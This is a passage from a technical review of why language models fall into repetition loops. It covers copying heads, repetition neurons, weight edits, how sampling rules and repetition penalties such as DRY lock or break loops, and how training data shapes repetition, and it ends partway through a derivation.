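Attention heads may not be the most important part of the copying mechanism. Each layer also has a feed-forward block, which processes every position separately. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in Pythia-70M, disabling the feed-forward block next to the strongest induction head damaged copying more than disabling the head did (2.16 compared with 1.41 on the study's scale).

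### Two routes to the same loop

A model tends to copy a phrase that is already repeated in its prompt. In practice, most loops begin after text that doesn't repeat, and Mahaut and Franzon asked whether the model produces both kinds of repetition in the same way.

Researchers took the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and had Pythia-1.4B continue them with greedy decoding. About 82 per cent of the continuations fell into a loop. For each of these, the researchers wrote a second prompt containing only the looping phrase, written twice. One such phrase was about ruthenium complexes being more efficient catalysts than iridium complexes. Both prompts led to the same endless output, so any difference inside the model could not be due to the words it was producing.

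After natural text, the model gave the loop's tokens high probability from the first cycle. After the copying prompt, these probabilities started much lower and rose sharply around the second cycle. In later cycles, the two conditions became more alike.

Part of this gap comes from how Mahaut and Franzon built the prompts. They kept a natural prompt only if greedy decoding had looped on it, so the first cycle consists of the tokens the model rated most probable in that context. In the copying condition, the first copy is a fragment that the model did not generate there. It lacks its original context and often starts mid-sentence. Some difference in starting confidence was therefore almost guaranteed.

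The researchers also estimated how far each attention head favoured the loop's next token over its strongest rival outside the loop. Two heads, one in layer 4 and one in layer 9, supported the loop in both conditions. After natural text, their support peaked only at the second cycle, when there were two identical stretches to match. Other heads differed between conditions, with one in layer 8 supporting the natural loops but working against the copied ones, and one in layer 10 active only in the copied ones.

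In the natural condition, many attention heads each contributed a little to the loop, whereas in the copying condition most had almost no influence and a few counteracted the loop, more strongly with each cycle.

Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop starts through a separate mechanism, and that its first few repetitions then activate the copying heads. Their measurements are consistent with this, but they didn't disable any heads, so they can't say whether a loop would have stopped without the two heads that both conditions share. How much the mechanisms differ between conditions also depends on the model. The smallest, Pythia-70M, relied on the same two heads in both.

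When a prompt contained several copies of a phrase, the model usually kept copying it, even when top-p sampling gave it a wide choice of tokens. After natural text, sampling often still led to a loop, but of different text than greedy decoding produced. For example, one natural prompt advertised a download of a *Justice League* film, and under greedy decoding the model endlessly repeated an advertisement for *Mortal Kombat: Legacy*. With p at 0.2, it looped on *Justice League* instead. With p at 0.6, it moved on to a sentence about the first DC Comics film with a strong female lead. The prompt that already contained copies of the *Mortal Kombat* text produced the same loop at every setting, including p = 1.

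### Confident loops and missing knowledge

In Mahaut and Franzon's natural loops, the model's confidence was already high when the loop began, with a narrow next-token distribution. This is a problem for the simple idea that uncertainty causes repetition, because an uncertain model's distribution should be spread out at that point.

One possible reply is that a model's internal uncertainty about a fact need not show in its output probabilities. For example, a model with no information about the title of a series' sixth episode may still assign a probability close to 1 to "The" as the title's first word.

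The reply is reasonable, but testing it requires a measure of uncertainty other than the output probabilities. Model size is a rough one, since larger models generally know more. In Mahaut and Franzon's experiment, natural openings led to loops 98.9 per cent of the time in the 70-million-parameter model, 82.5 per cent in the 1.4-billion one and 83.1 per cent in the 6.9-billion one. The smallest model was clearly the worst, but a fivefold increase in size after that brought no improvement. (The samples for the smallest and largest models were only 1,000 sentences each, and the researchers ran parts of the largest model's analysis at reduced precision.)

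Larger Pythia models did repeat less on the list questions that Ivgi and colleagues used. Those questions asked for specific facts, whereas an unfinished sentence can continue in many ways. Missing knowledge may therefore contribute more to repetition in answers to questions than in open-ended text, where greedy decoding and copying can produce a loop even when the model isn't missing any knowledge.

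It is also unclear which kind of loop starts with high confidence. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pair of mechanisms but links high confidence to the copying circuit. It describes natural repetition as a fallback that emerges very early in training, in which attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. Both accounts hold that loops can arise in more than one way, which is easier to defend than any claim about the loops' confidence.

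### Removing the copies

If earlier copies sustain a loop, hiding them from the model should end it. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of past tokens in a cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. Deleting part of the cache prevents later tokens from attending to that part, even though the words remain in the answer.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, based a remedy on this. Their program detects a lasting drop in variety, then deletes the repeated stretch from the cache. On prompts designed to cause loops, the loop rate fell by more than 90 percentage points. The program also discards much of the other text, keeping only the opening and a thin sample of the rest, so removing the repeated text may not account for the whole effect. Even so, the result is hard to explain if the question alone causes the loop.

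A much smaller change, made earlier, can also reduce looping. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found the point in each looping text where the repeated phrase first began to recur. They replaced only the next two tokens with alternatives from the model's two most probable candidates, then let the model continue. In a set of 1,000 texts from a Llama model, the share with loops fell from 26.6 to 10.8 per cent under greedy decoding and from 5.9 to 0.7 per cent under sampling.

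We would expect this if repetition reinforces itself. At the first recurrence, the model has only one earlier copy to imitate, and a plausible alternative is still almost as likely. Under greedy decoding, however, about two in five of the loops survived or were replaced by new ones, so in those cases something more than two unlucky tokens was making the model repeat itself.

### Repetition neurons

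Other experiments change the model instead of the text. A feed-forward block has thousands of neurons, each producing one number, its activation, for every token. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that become more active during a loop.

Researchers collected 1,000 texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. In each text, the model had fallen into repeating a phrase. For every neuron, they calculated the average activation over the 30 tokens before the phrase appeared for the second time, and again over the 30 tokens from that point on. They ranked the neurons by the difference between the two averages and called the top-ranked ones "repetition neurons". Most were in the last layer, with a smaller group in the middle of the network. In Gemma-2B, the top neurons became more active as the repetition went on.

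A neuron could be active during a loop because it responds to repetition, without causing it. To test this, Hiraoka and Inui set the repetition neurons to zero at the start of the loop in 100 new texts per model. The number of looping texts fell by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings, which was more than when they switched off random neurons.

They concluded that these neurons account for roughly 30 per cent of the problem and asked what causes the other 70. But the 30 per cent figure may be too low, because other neurons may take over when these are switched off.

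Hiraoka and Inui also raised the activation of repetition neurons in texts that had not looped. In one example, Gemma-2B was writing about stainless steel sink drains. It finished its sentence, then began to copy what it had written before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons promote copying in general rather than storing particular phrases. However, raising the activation of random neurons also caused many loops. Disturbing the model in almost any way may be enough to cause a loop, so a loop that appears after an intervention is weak evidence that the altered neurons normally produce loops.

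*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) describes a related experiment on features, which are patterns of activity spread across a model. Activating features linked to repetition caused more repetition in GPT-2 small than in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B.

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) studied neurons and induction heads together in Llama-3.1-8B. In one task, the model saw ten examples with the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar", then had to tell strings with a pattern, such as XHXH, from strings without one, such as ZEWF. They measured recall, the share of patterned items that the model labelled correctly.

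| Parts switched off | Fall in recall on five pattern tasks (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons, middle layers | 2 to 7 |
| 250 repetition neurons, last layers | 38 to 68 |
| 31 induction heads (of 1,024) | 53 to 77 |

Removing both the induction heads and the late neurons raised the loss above 90 per cent on three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues infer that the induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons that enforce it.

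The larger loss from removing both the heads and the neurons doesn't establish that order. In a strict chain, completely breaking one link would stop everything, so breaking another would add nothing. We would expect a larger loss if the two worked side by side, but a partly damaged chain could also produce one. Recording the neurons while the heads are off would be a better test.

Switching off induction heads also reduced repetition in 100 texts that had contained loops. But switching off random heads reduced it somewhat too, and switching off more than the top 3 per cent of induction heads brought some of it back. Silencing the late-layer neurons cut repetition by up to 40 per cent, but in one translation test it lowered BLEU, the standard quality score, by 12 points. Silencing the middle-layer neurons reduced repetition while changing translation scores by less than a point.

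### Editing the weights of Gemma 4

Lazaridis and colleagues permanently changed the Gemma 4 models that had looped on lists of constellations and television episodes. For each model, they recorded a looping answer, estimated which components made the loop's next token more likely, and tested changes to the highest-ranked ones. In the 26B model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised sub-networks, called experts, they disabled experts instead of neurons.

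In the smallest model, E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 answers used to develop the edit. On new random seeds and reworded prompts, the same edit reduced loops only from 6 to 4 in 96 answers, removing five and creating three.

For the main test, the researchers gave E2B a two-neuron edit. They also made five random edits to each model, each changing the same number of components in the same layers in the same way. In all, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers.

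| Gemma 4 model | Selected edit | Loops before and after (of 96) | Fewer loops than all five random edits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 neuron reversed, 1 amplified | 6 → 1 | Only with thinking off |
| E4B | 3 neurons silenced | 18 → 2 | Yes, in both modes |
| 26B | 3 experts disabled | 9 → 6 | No |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons silenced | 13 → 3 | Only with thinking on |

The best evidence comes from the E4B model. Silencing three of its 430,080 neurons nearly eliminated the loops, and no random choice of three neurons in the same layer did as well. The 26B result could be due to chance. The 31B model had no loops to remove with thinking off, so its result is uninformative.

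All 46 loops occurred on reworded versions of the earlier prompts, and the two new requests caused none even without the edit. So the experiment shows that an edit can carry over to new wordings and seeds, but it hardly tests whether the edit would stop loops on a new subject.

Stopping a loop didn't always improve the answer. The edited E2B gave 70 per cent of the correct items on the test lists, down from 80 per cent, and finished fewer answers.

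### What "a repetition circuit" can mean

If one fixed set of neurons produced every loop in a model, the ranking should be much the same for every looping answer. Lazaridis and colleagues checked this with six looping answers each from E4B and 31B. The rankings had almost nothing in common, even for answers to the same prompt. Their average correlation was 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The layer with the strongest effect was never the one the researchers had chosen to edit.

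The layers that boost a repeated token most are not always the best place to edit a model. In E2B, layers 13 to 15 boosted the loop token most, but changes there worked less well than changes in layers 10 and 12. The failure may start in earlier layers, where a change might keep the model from entering the loop.

In the 31B model, different loops may use different neurons. Silencing the neurons that ranked highly for both *Firefly* and *The Wire* left 9 to 11 loops in 64 answers, while silencing the top neurons from either list left none. But the shared group had at most 33 neurons and the combined group had over a thousand, so the difference may only reflect the number of neurons silenced. Silencing 1,000 neurons chosen by the sum of their two scores left one loop.

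The term "repetition circuit" is safest for components of a particular model whose removal makes certain loops rarer, and does so more reliably than removing similar components at random. The three neurons in E4B qualify. The pair of heads that copies "oranges" is a circuit in a fuller sense, because researchers can describe what each head does. Loops use this circuit, but its function is copying, and disabling it also damages the model's ability to learn from examples.

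None of the experiments has found a single component that all repetition depends on. When Lazaridis and colleagues silenced the three E2B neurons that most strongly supported its loops, 4 of the original 13 loops remained. In those four answers, the model still repeated the name of a constellation, though not always the same one.

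## Why a loop, once started, may never end

Lee and colleagues show that the share of texts taken over by a loop can't exceed the chance of entering one multiplied by sⁿ, where s is the highest chance of staying in the loop at any step and n is the number of steps the loop has to last. Halving the chance of entry halves this limit, but lowering s from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts it by almost two-thirds over a hundred steps, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37 and 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.13.

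Chen and Wang start from a text that already repeats a phrase and work out when the model can still stop repeating it, leaving aside how the loop begins.

### The survival rule

While a loop lasts, the text repeats the same phrase, so each next token is predictable. Researchers can give a model the repeated text and measure the probability it assigns to the loop's next token at every position, without waiting for the model to loop by itself.

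To complete another copy, the model has to produce every token of the phrase again. If the phrase has L tokens and the sampling rule picks them with probabilities q(1) to q(L), the chance of completing the copy is

Q = q(1) × q(2) × … × q(L).

Let Q(n) be this chance when the text already contains n copies. Starting from k copies,

P(at least m more copies) = Q(k) × Q(k+1) × … × Q(k+m−1).

Suppose a repeated phrase has five tokens and each continues the loop with probability 0.99. Then the probability Q of repeating the whole phrase once more is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. If Q stays the same, the average number of further copies is Q/(1 − Q), which is about 19. With a probability of 0.999 per token, the average is about 199.

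In practice, the chance of completing another copy tends to rise, because repetition reinforces itself. A loop can then last forever even though no token is ever certain. Suppose the chance of failing to complete the nth copy is 1/n². A loop starting its second copy then has a 50 per cent chance of never ending. If the chance of failure is 1/n instead, the loop is sure to end eventually, because the terms 1/n add up to infinity, whereas the terms 1/n² have a finite sum.

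### When the sampling rule locks a loop

Adding top-p sampling with p = 0.9 to the five-token example keeps both loops from ending as long as the raw probabilities stay at 0.9 or above. A token with a probability of 0.99 reaches the 0.9 share by itself, so the software discards every other token and rescales 0.99 to 1. The same happens at 0.999.

Other sampling rules lock a loop under different conditions. The table includes min-p, a newer rule that keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction β of the top token's.

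| Sampling rule | The loop's next token is locked when |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | it is more probable than any other token |
| Top-p, with p above 0.5 | its probability is at least p |
| Min-p | every other token has less than β times its probability |
| Sampling from all tokens | never |

Min-p can leave a loop token as the only option even when that token is far from certain. With β = 0.1 and a loop token at a probability of 0.5, min-p keeps only the loop token if no other token has a probability above 0.04. Top-p 0.9 would keep at least ten alternatives in that case.

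Lowering the temperature makes locks more likely if the software applies it before top-p. Suppose the loop token has probability q and a single rival has the rest. A temperature of 0.7 raises the odds q/(1 − q) to the power 1/0.7. Top-p 0.9 locks the token once the new odds reach 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the original odds need to be only 9^0.7, or about 4.66, which means a q of about 0.82. At the temperature of 0.6 that developers recommend for Llama, the threshold is 0.79. If several rivals share the remaining probability, the threshold is even lower.

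The widely used Transformers library applies temperature before truncation. llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, truncates first by default, so its temperature setting doesn't affect which tokens lock.

### How often loops lock

Chen and Wang measured these probabilities in eleven instruction-trained models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated English and Chinese Wikipedia sentences, along with hand-written dialogue, list items and code, up to 200 times. A typical token's probability was above the 0.9 threshold after a single copy. Whole phrases took longer to reach it, because the model can leave the loop at any token that is still uncertain. Depending on the model, it took 5 to 71 copies for every token's probability to be above 0.9 in half of the sentences.

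They then checked 150 phrases per model to see which stayed locked throughout the last ten copies. Between 71 and 100 per cent did under top-p 0.9, and between 85 and 100 per cent did under min-p 0.1. None did without truncation. The researchers supplied the copies, so these figures measure how firmly a loop holds once it exists, not how often models enter one.

A loop can also reach the length limit without a lock. Chen and Wang asked models for structured output, such as JSON (a common data format), tables and logs, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped until the limit in 59 of 360 answers and Llama-3.1-8B in 54. At the same temperature of 0.6 but without truncation, which rules out locks, the counts were still 53 and 40. At a temperature of 1, they fell to 24 and 0. In these runs, the low temperature mattered more than truncation.

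In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a direct way to remove locks. They had models write 16,000 tokens and required the sampling rule to keep at least two candidates at every step. At a temperature of 1 this did almost nothing, because sampling almost never picks a second candidate with a probability of one in a million.

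At a temperature of 2, the same change cut loops from 75 to 2 per cent under top-nσ, a rule that keeps only tokens with scores close to the highest. The text was still poor, averaging 3.3 out of 10 from an AI judge. The researchers had also disabled the end-of-text token, so the models could not escape a loop by ending their output. Ordinary users would probably see fewer loops than these models produced.

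### Fixed and growing penalties

Many systems discourage repetition by lowering the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each such token's score once, while a frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every earlier occurrence.

If only the loop token receives a penalty d, its log-odds fall by d. Under top-p 0.9, the loop stays locked if the reduced log-odds are at least ln 9, or about 2.2. A penalty of 1 therefore raises the probability the token needs before the penalty to keep the loop locked from 0.9 to 0.961, and a penalty of 3 raises it to 0.9945. After 200 copies, the typical log-odds in the eleven models ranged from 6 to 18, so a small fixed penalty often makes no difference.

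A frequency penalty that covers the whole text grows with every repetition and can eventually outweigh the high scores the model gives the repeated tokens. But llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens by default, so a 16-token phrase fits into that window only four times. At 0.5 per occurrence, the penalty on a token that appears once in the phrase never exceeds 2, however long the loop runs.

| Penalty added to top-p 0.9 | Phrases still locked (range across eleven models) |
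|---|---|
| None | 71–100% |
| Presence penalty of 1 | 19–100% |
| Frequency penalty of 0.5, last 64 tokens | 15–99% |
| Multiplicative penalty of 1.1, last 64 tokens | 7–99% |
| Frequency penalty, whole text | 0% |

The low figures of 19, 15 and 7 per cent all come from Gemma-2-2B. In the other ten models, at least 31 per cent of phrases stayed locked under each of the three bounded penalties.

The multiplicative penalty, which most software calls the repetition penalty, divides a repeated token's score by a constant if the score is positive and multiplies it by the constant if the score is negative. Its strength therefore depends on where a model's scores lie relative to zero. Suppose a repeated token has a score of 13 and a new one has 12. A penalty of 1.3 lowers the repeated token's score to 10, below the new token's. Scores of 0 and −1 give the same probabilities as 13 and 12, but the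 penalty then has no effect, because 0 divided by 1.3 is 0.

In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) tested this by adding 5 to every score in one run and subtracting 5 in another. With a penalty of 1.3, 58 to 96 per cent of the greedily chosen tokens differed between the two runs. Once the two texts diverge, they stay different, so the percentage mostly reflects how early they diverged. The same penalty also cut the share of valid JSON answers from 97 to 23 per cent.

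Penalties that grow with each repetition also cause problems. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) found that in long chains of thought, a frequency penalty eventually bans common tokens that every text needs. With a penalty of 0.3, the reasoning model QwQ-32B repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then began repeating another. In Chen and Wang's structured tasks, a whole-text frequency penalty of 0.1 reduced the number of Llama answers that looped until the output limit from 54 to 7. But the number of answers containing a loop rose from 58 to 85, and the share of requested items that the model supplied fell from 66 to 43 per cent.

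Ginart and colleagues propose a repetition penalty based on file compression. It looks for exact matches in the last 512 tokens and penalises longer and more recent matches more heavily. With it, two reasoning models produced virtually no loops on science and mathematics questions, even under greedy decoding, without losing accuracy.

This penalty is also bounded. At the strength used, it can change the gap between the scores of a looping token and an unseen one by at most about 2.7, which is too little to break most established loops. It probably works by discouraging the first few repeats, before the phrase has become very likely.

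### DRY's blind spot

DRY ("don't repeat yourself") penalizes a token that would extend an exact repeat, and the penalty grows with the length of that repeat. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) gives the default penalty as 0.8 × 1.75^(n−2), where n is the length of the match so far and must be at least 2. The penalty is 1.4 for a match of three tokens and about 70 for a match of ten.

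In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, DRY reduced the share of tokens that extended a repeat of four or more tokens from 12.4 to 6.5 per cent. Penalising random tokens just as often only lowered it to 12.1 per cent, so DRY's effect comes from targeting tokens that would extend a repeat. However, the texts were at most 256 tokens long, too short to observe what happens to a loop that runs for thousands.

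Formatting has to repeat, so DRY doesn't match text across newlines, colons, quotation marks or asterisks. It also never penalises these characters, which are called sequence breakers. Weidmann and colleagues found that DRY penalised a token the format required at 28.4 per cent of steps without sequence breakers, and at 1.2 per cent with them.

Chen and Wang point out that the breakers also limit the penalty. If the longest run without a breaker in the looping phrase is g tokens, a match can be at most g − 1 tokens long, and the penalty can't exceed 0.8 × 1.75^(g−3) for g of 3 or more. The maximum is 4.3 for g = 6 and 13.1 for g = 8. A JSON record has a colon or quotation mark every few tokens, so the penalty may be no larger after a thousand copies than after three.

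To test this, Chen and Wang inserted colons into ordinary sentences at regular intervals, repeated the sentences, and counted how many of the locked ones stayed locked under DRY. All of them did with a colon after every two tokens, 61 per cent with a colon after every six, and 0.2 per cent with a colon after every eight. When they used semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY unlocked all 2,843 sentences.

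The same limit appeared in text the models wrote freely. Across six models, DRY reduced loops from 448 to 199, and every remaining loop had a g of 7 or less. Loops are most common in structured output. Under the recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21 per cent of structured answers and in none of its prose.

Removing the breakers eliminated the loops in two models, but it also cut the share of valid JSON from 31 to 18 per cent in Qwen3-4B and from 27 to 11 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

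### Counting the copies

Chen and Wang solve this with a count term that ignores breakers. It counts how often the last 24 tokens occurred earlier, followed by the same next token. At two occurrences it subtracts 0.8 from that next token's score, and the penalty triples with each further occurrence, to 2.4, 7.2, 21.6 and 64.8. The largest penalty needed to rule out a lock in their measurements was 37.6, so six occurrences are enough.

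They tested it on 1,800 structured answers from five models. The count term can replace DRY's match-length penalty or be used alongside it, in which case the larger of the two penalties applies.

| Sampling | Answers with a loop | Loops that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With DRY and the count term | 34 | 0 |
| With the count term only | 92 | 1 |

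Loops still began, but with both penalties they ended after a median of six copies in Qwen3-4B and five in Llama-3.1-8B. Some exact loops turned into looser repetition. The share of Qwen answers with no exact loop but mostly near-duplicate lines rose from 8.9 per cent with DRY to 12.2 per cent with both penalties. The share with either kind of repetition fell from 21.1 to 14.4 per cent.

### What penalties do to useful repetition

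Worked solutions in mathematics repeat expressions from line to line, and DRY starts to penalise a repeat after only a few tokens. Chen and Wang measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on the harder MATH-500.

| Model and test | Recommended settings | With DRY | With DRY and the count term | Count term only, change from recommended settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | 92.3% | −0.6 points |
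| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% | +0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | 78.3% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | 39.4% | −1.0 points |

In one case, Qwen correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2), then gave its final answer as (a + 5)(a + 2). Many of its other failures on MATH-500 were answers that hit the token limit.

Weidmann and colleagues had found that DRY barely changed Llama-3-70B's score on GSM8K, which was 92.1 per cent without it and 92.0 per cent with it. A multiplicative penalty lowered the score to 88.4 per cent. Their version of DRY looked back 1,024 tokens, compared with 4,096 in Chen and Wang's tests. When Chen and Wang shortened their range to match, Qwen recovered 5 points on MATH-500 but stayed 9.2 points below its normal score, and Llama's score hardly changed. Weidmann and colleagues' larger model and easier problems may explain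 the rest of the difference between the two teams' results, but neither team tested a large model on MATH-500.

DRY's failures at requested copying, described earlier, can come from small changes in spacing. In ten tasks, a note of more than 25 tokens had to appear unchanged in every record of a table or data file. With DRY, both models scored zero on all ten because they put extra spaces in later copies of the note, which broke the exact match and so avoided the penalty.

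The count term alone recovers nearly half of the successful copies lost under DRY. In a longer, stricter version of the earlier copying tasks, with 160 attempts per model, Qwen succeeded 76 times and Llama 62 times with the count term alone, compared with 29 and 17 under DRY and 126 and 120 with the recommended settings. But a rule that counts copies will always interfere when a user wants many of them.

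### What the length of a loop measures

Raising the temperature gives a model more chances to leave a loop, but it doesn't remove whatever caused the loop. Pipis and colleagues found that higher temperatures ended most loops in open reasoning models, but two small models still wrote much longer chains of thought than the larger model whose output they were trained on.

How long a loop lasts therefore depends on the sampling rule as well as the model. When Chen and Wang sampled from all tokens, the typical chance of leaving the loop after 200 copies was about 1 in 10 per copy for Llama-3.2-3B and about 1 in 6,000 for Qwen3-8B. If those chances stayed constant, Llama would write about 9 more copies on average and Qwen about 6,000. Under top-p 0.9, at least 95 per cent of the test phrases were locked in both models, and a user would see the same line repeated up to the length limit.

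## How training leaves models prone to loops

A sampling rule can prolong a loop, but it works on probabilities the model learned in training. One explanation for loops is that the training text contains repetition, which models learn to imitate and then overdo. Another is that the fault lies in the trained network, since two models can learn different things from the same text and either can learn some of it badly.

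### Words that many others lead to

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) starts with a simplified model that predicts each word from the previous word alone. Under greedy decoding, such a model must loop unless it produces the end-of-text token. Once a word repeats, the same words follow it as before and lead back to it.

When a model samples its words, whether it repeats itself depends partly on chance. Fu and colleagues argue that repeats are most likely around words with high inflow, which is the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of the probability that each other word leads to the word in question. If "in" follows "involved" with probability 0.8, "interested" with 0.7 and "rich" with 0.5, and never follows anything else, its inflow is 2.0. A text that keeps returning to the same word has more opportunities to continue from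 it in the same way, and they conclude that language itself causes the problem.

The argument is extended to real models by assuming that their probabilities differ from the simplified model's by small random amounts that average zero. This assumption is doubtful in a loop, because each repetition pushes the same probabilities up.

Their remedy merges high-inflow pairs into single vocabulary items, so that "involved in" becomes one word. They compared it with top-p sampling after tuning both to produce text about as predictable as human writing. Merging modestly lowered the share of repeated word sequences, from 19.5 to 15.6 per cent. Their sample output still contains a soft loop, in which nearly identical sentences place a battalion in Operation Iraqi Freedom in April 1971, then in January, March and April of the same year.

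### Repetition in the training text

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) tested the role of the training text more directly. Their main measure, rep-2, is the share of two-word sequences that repeat an earlier one. "The cat saw the cat" has four such sequences, and the last repeats the first, so its rep-2 is 25 per cent.

Researchers sorted each of five text collections by rep-2, divided each collection into six parts of equal length, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Under greedy decoding, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training text.

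Sorting documents by how repetitive they are can't establish the cause, because repetitive documents may differ in other ways too. Li and colleagues ran a better test by keeping all the text and using repetition dropout, which hides repeated word sequences from the model's attention 60 per cent of the time during training. A control hides the same number of random tokens. Neither method hides anything when the trained model generates text.

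| Training text | Rep-2 of human text | Normal training | Random tokens hidden | Repeats hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.6% | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% |
| FreeLaw (legal documents) | 2.8% | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 4.5% | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% |

This is the best evidence for the data explanation, but it also supports the network explanation. The repeated words were still in the training text and the model had to predict them, but it couldn't rely as much on their earlier occurrences, so training encouraged copying less. The two explanations may therefore describe stages of one process, in which repetitive text trains a network to copy and the copying then sustains loops.

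Repetition dropout raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 22 to 28. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, so the model had become worse at predicting human text. Li and colleagues examined 300 human repetitions and found that about half served a grammatical purpose, a quarter concerned the topic, and a quarter were set phrases such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrence noticeably worsened the model's predictions only for the topic words.

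They also retested the inflow theory. Merging all high-inflow pairs in the Wikipedia text lowered rep-2 from 47.1 to 41.9 per cent. Merging only the pairs that repeated within a passage lowered it almost as much, to 43.6 per cent, although this affected about a quarter as many words. Merging the same number of high-inflow pairs, chosen at random, raised rep-2 to 52.4 per cent. High inflow seems to matter mainly when it coincides with repetition.

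Training on instructions doesn't always reduce repetition. Llama-2-7B's rep-2 fell from 47.8 per cent to 15.1 per cent after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition. When Li and colleagues instead trained the model on an instruction set built from Wikipedia text, rep-2 rose to 54.1 per cent. The two sets differ in more than repetition, though, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the dropout experiment.

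### The same text, different loops

If the training text alone determined how a model loops, models of similar size trained on the same text should loop alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 existing models in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*.

The census gives a model two random tokens, takes its most probable next token, and then keeps only the latest two tokens as input for the next step. It repeats this from 96 starting pairs per model and counts how many end on a token that predicts itself, such as a line break followed by endless line breaks. A model is a "funnel" if at least 30 per cent of its starts end on a self-repeating token and at least 30 per cent end on the same token. Eight of the 17 models were funnels.

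The most useful comparison involves models trained on the Pile, a large public text collection.

| Model | Parameters | Starts ending on a self-repeating token | Most common final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 46% | line break |
| RWKV | 430 million | 1% | "time" |
| Mamba | 370 million | 1% | "first" |
| Pythia | 160 million | 43% | line break |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 5% | "side" |
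| RWKV | 169 million | 0% | line break |
| Mamba | 130 million | 0% | "The" |

Pythia was a funnel at all four sizes in the census, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, while GPT-Neo was not a funnel at any of three sizes up to 2.7 billion. The type of network can't explain the split. RWKV and Mamba are not transformers, but GPT-Neo and Pythia both are, and they come from the same laboratory.

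The two larger GPT-Neo models also reached the line break more often than any other token, in 54 and 59 per cent of starts, but almost never stayed there. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines which token a model reaches, and something in the trained network determines whether that token repeats.

The procedure has to loop eventually, just as greedy decoding does in a model that conditions only on the previous word, so the results don't show that GPT-Neo avoids loops. The census separates single-token loops from longer cycles, which may take a long time to appear.

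The two-token context is also far from normal use. When Vera Zúñiga extended it to 16 tokens, the self-repeating endings disappeared in four of six models. Placing nine tokens of text before the starting pair could change a model's class, but the census used no prompt. The census is also observational, and the model families differ in their training schedules and many other choices. It therefore can't show which difference matters or refute the findings of an experiment that changed the training itself.

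Two further tests in the census address the data explanation. In the first, a version of Pythia trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed was still a funnel (43 per cent of starts, compared with 46). But it was trained on the smaller collection about one and a half times over, which reintroduced some repetition. In the second, the most common final token had very high inflow in 12 of 13 models, but frequent words generally do, because many words lead to them. When compared with 50 tokens of similar frequency, the final token had unusually high inflow in only one model.

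### When the right step is hard to learn

Looping is a different problem in reasoning models, because good reasoning includes going back, checking and starting again. Pipis and colleagues argue that these models loop because they learn some steps much better than others.

They tested open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. A response counted as a loop if the same 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its responses. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4 per cent. The smaller model looped on 51 per cent of attempts at the 20 hardest problems and 13 per cent of attempts at the 20 easiest.

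If a student model learned its teacher's probabilities exactly, it would loop as often as the teacher. The gap between 30 and 4 per cent therefore suggests errors in learning, but it doesn't explain why those errors would produce loops and not just wrong answers.

Suppose a student meets n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. In every situation, the teacher takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and a circular step, such as restating the problem, with probability p. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. Call these q₀ for the circular step and q₁ to qₙ for the n candidate steps. Training minimises the average loss,

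loss = −p ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ),

while the probabilities must add up to one. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one step to another gains nothing. This requires the weight of each logarithm, divided by the corresponding probability, to be the same for every step:

p/q₀ = ((1 − p)/n)/qᵢ.

The weights add up to one, and so do the probabilities, so both ratios equal 1. The result is

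q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n.

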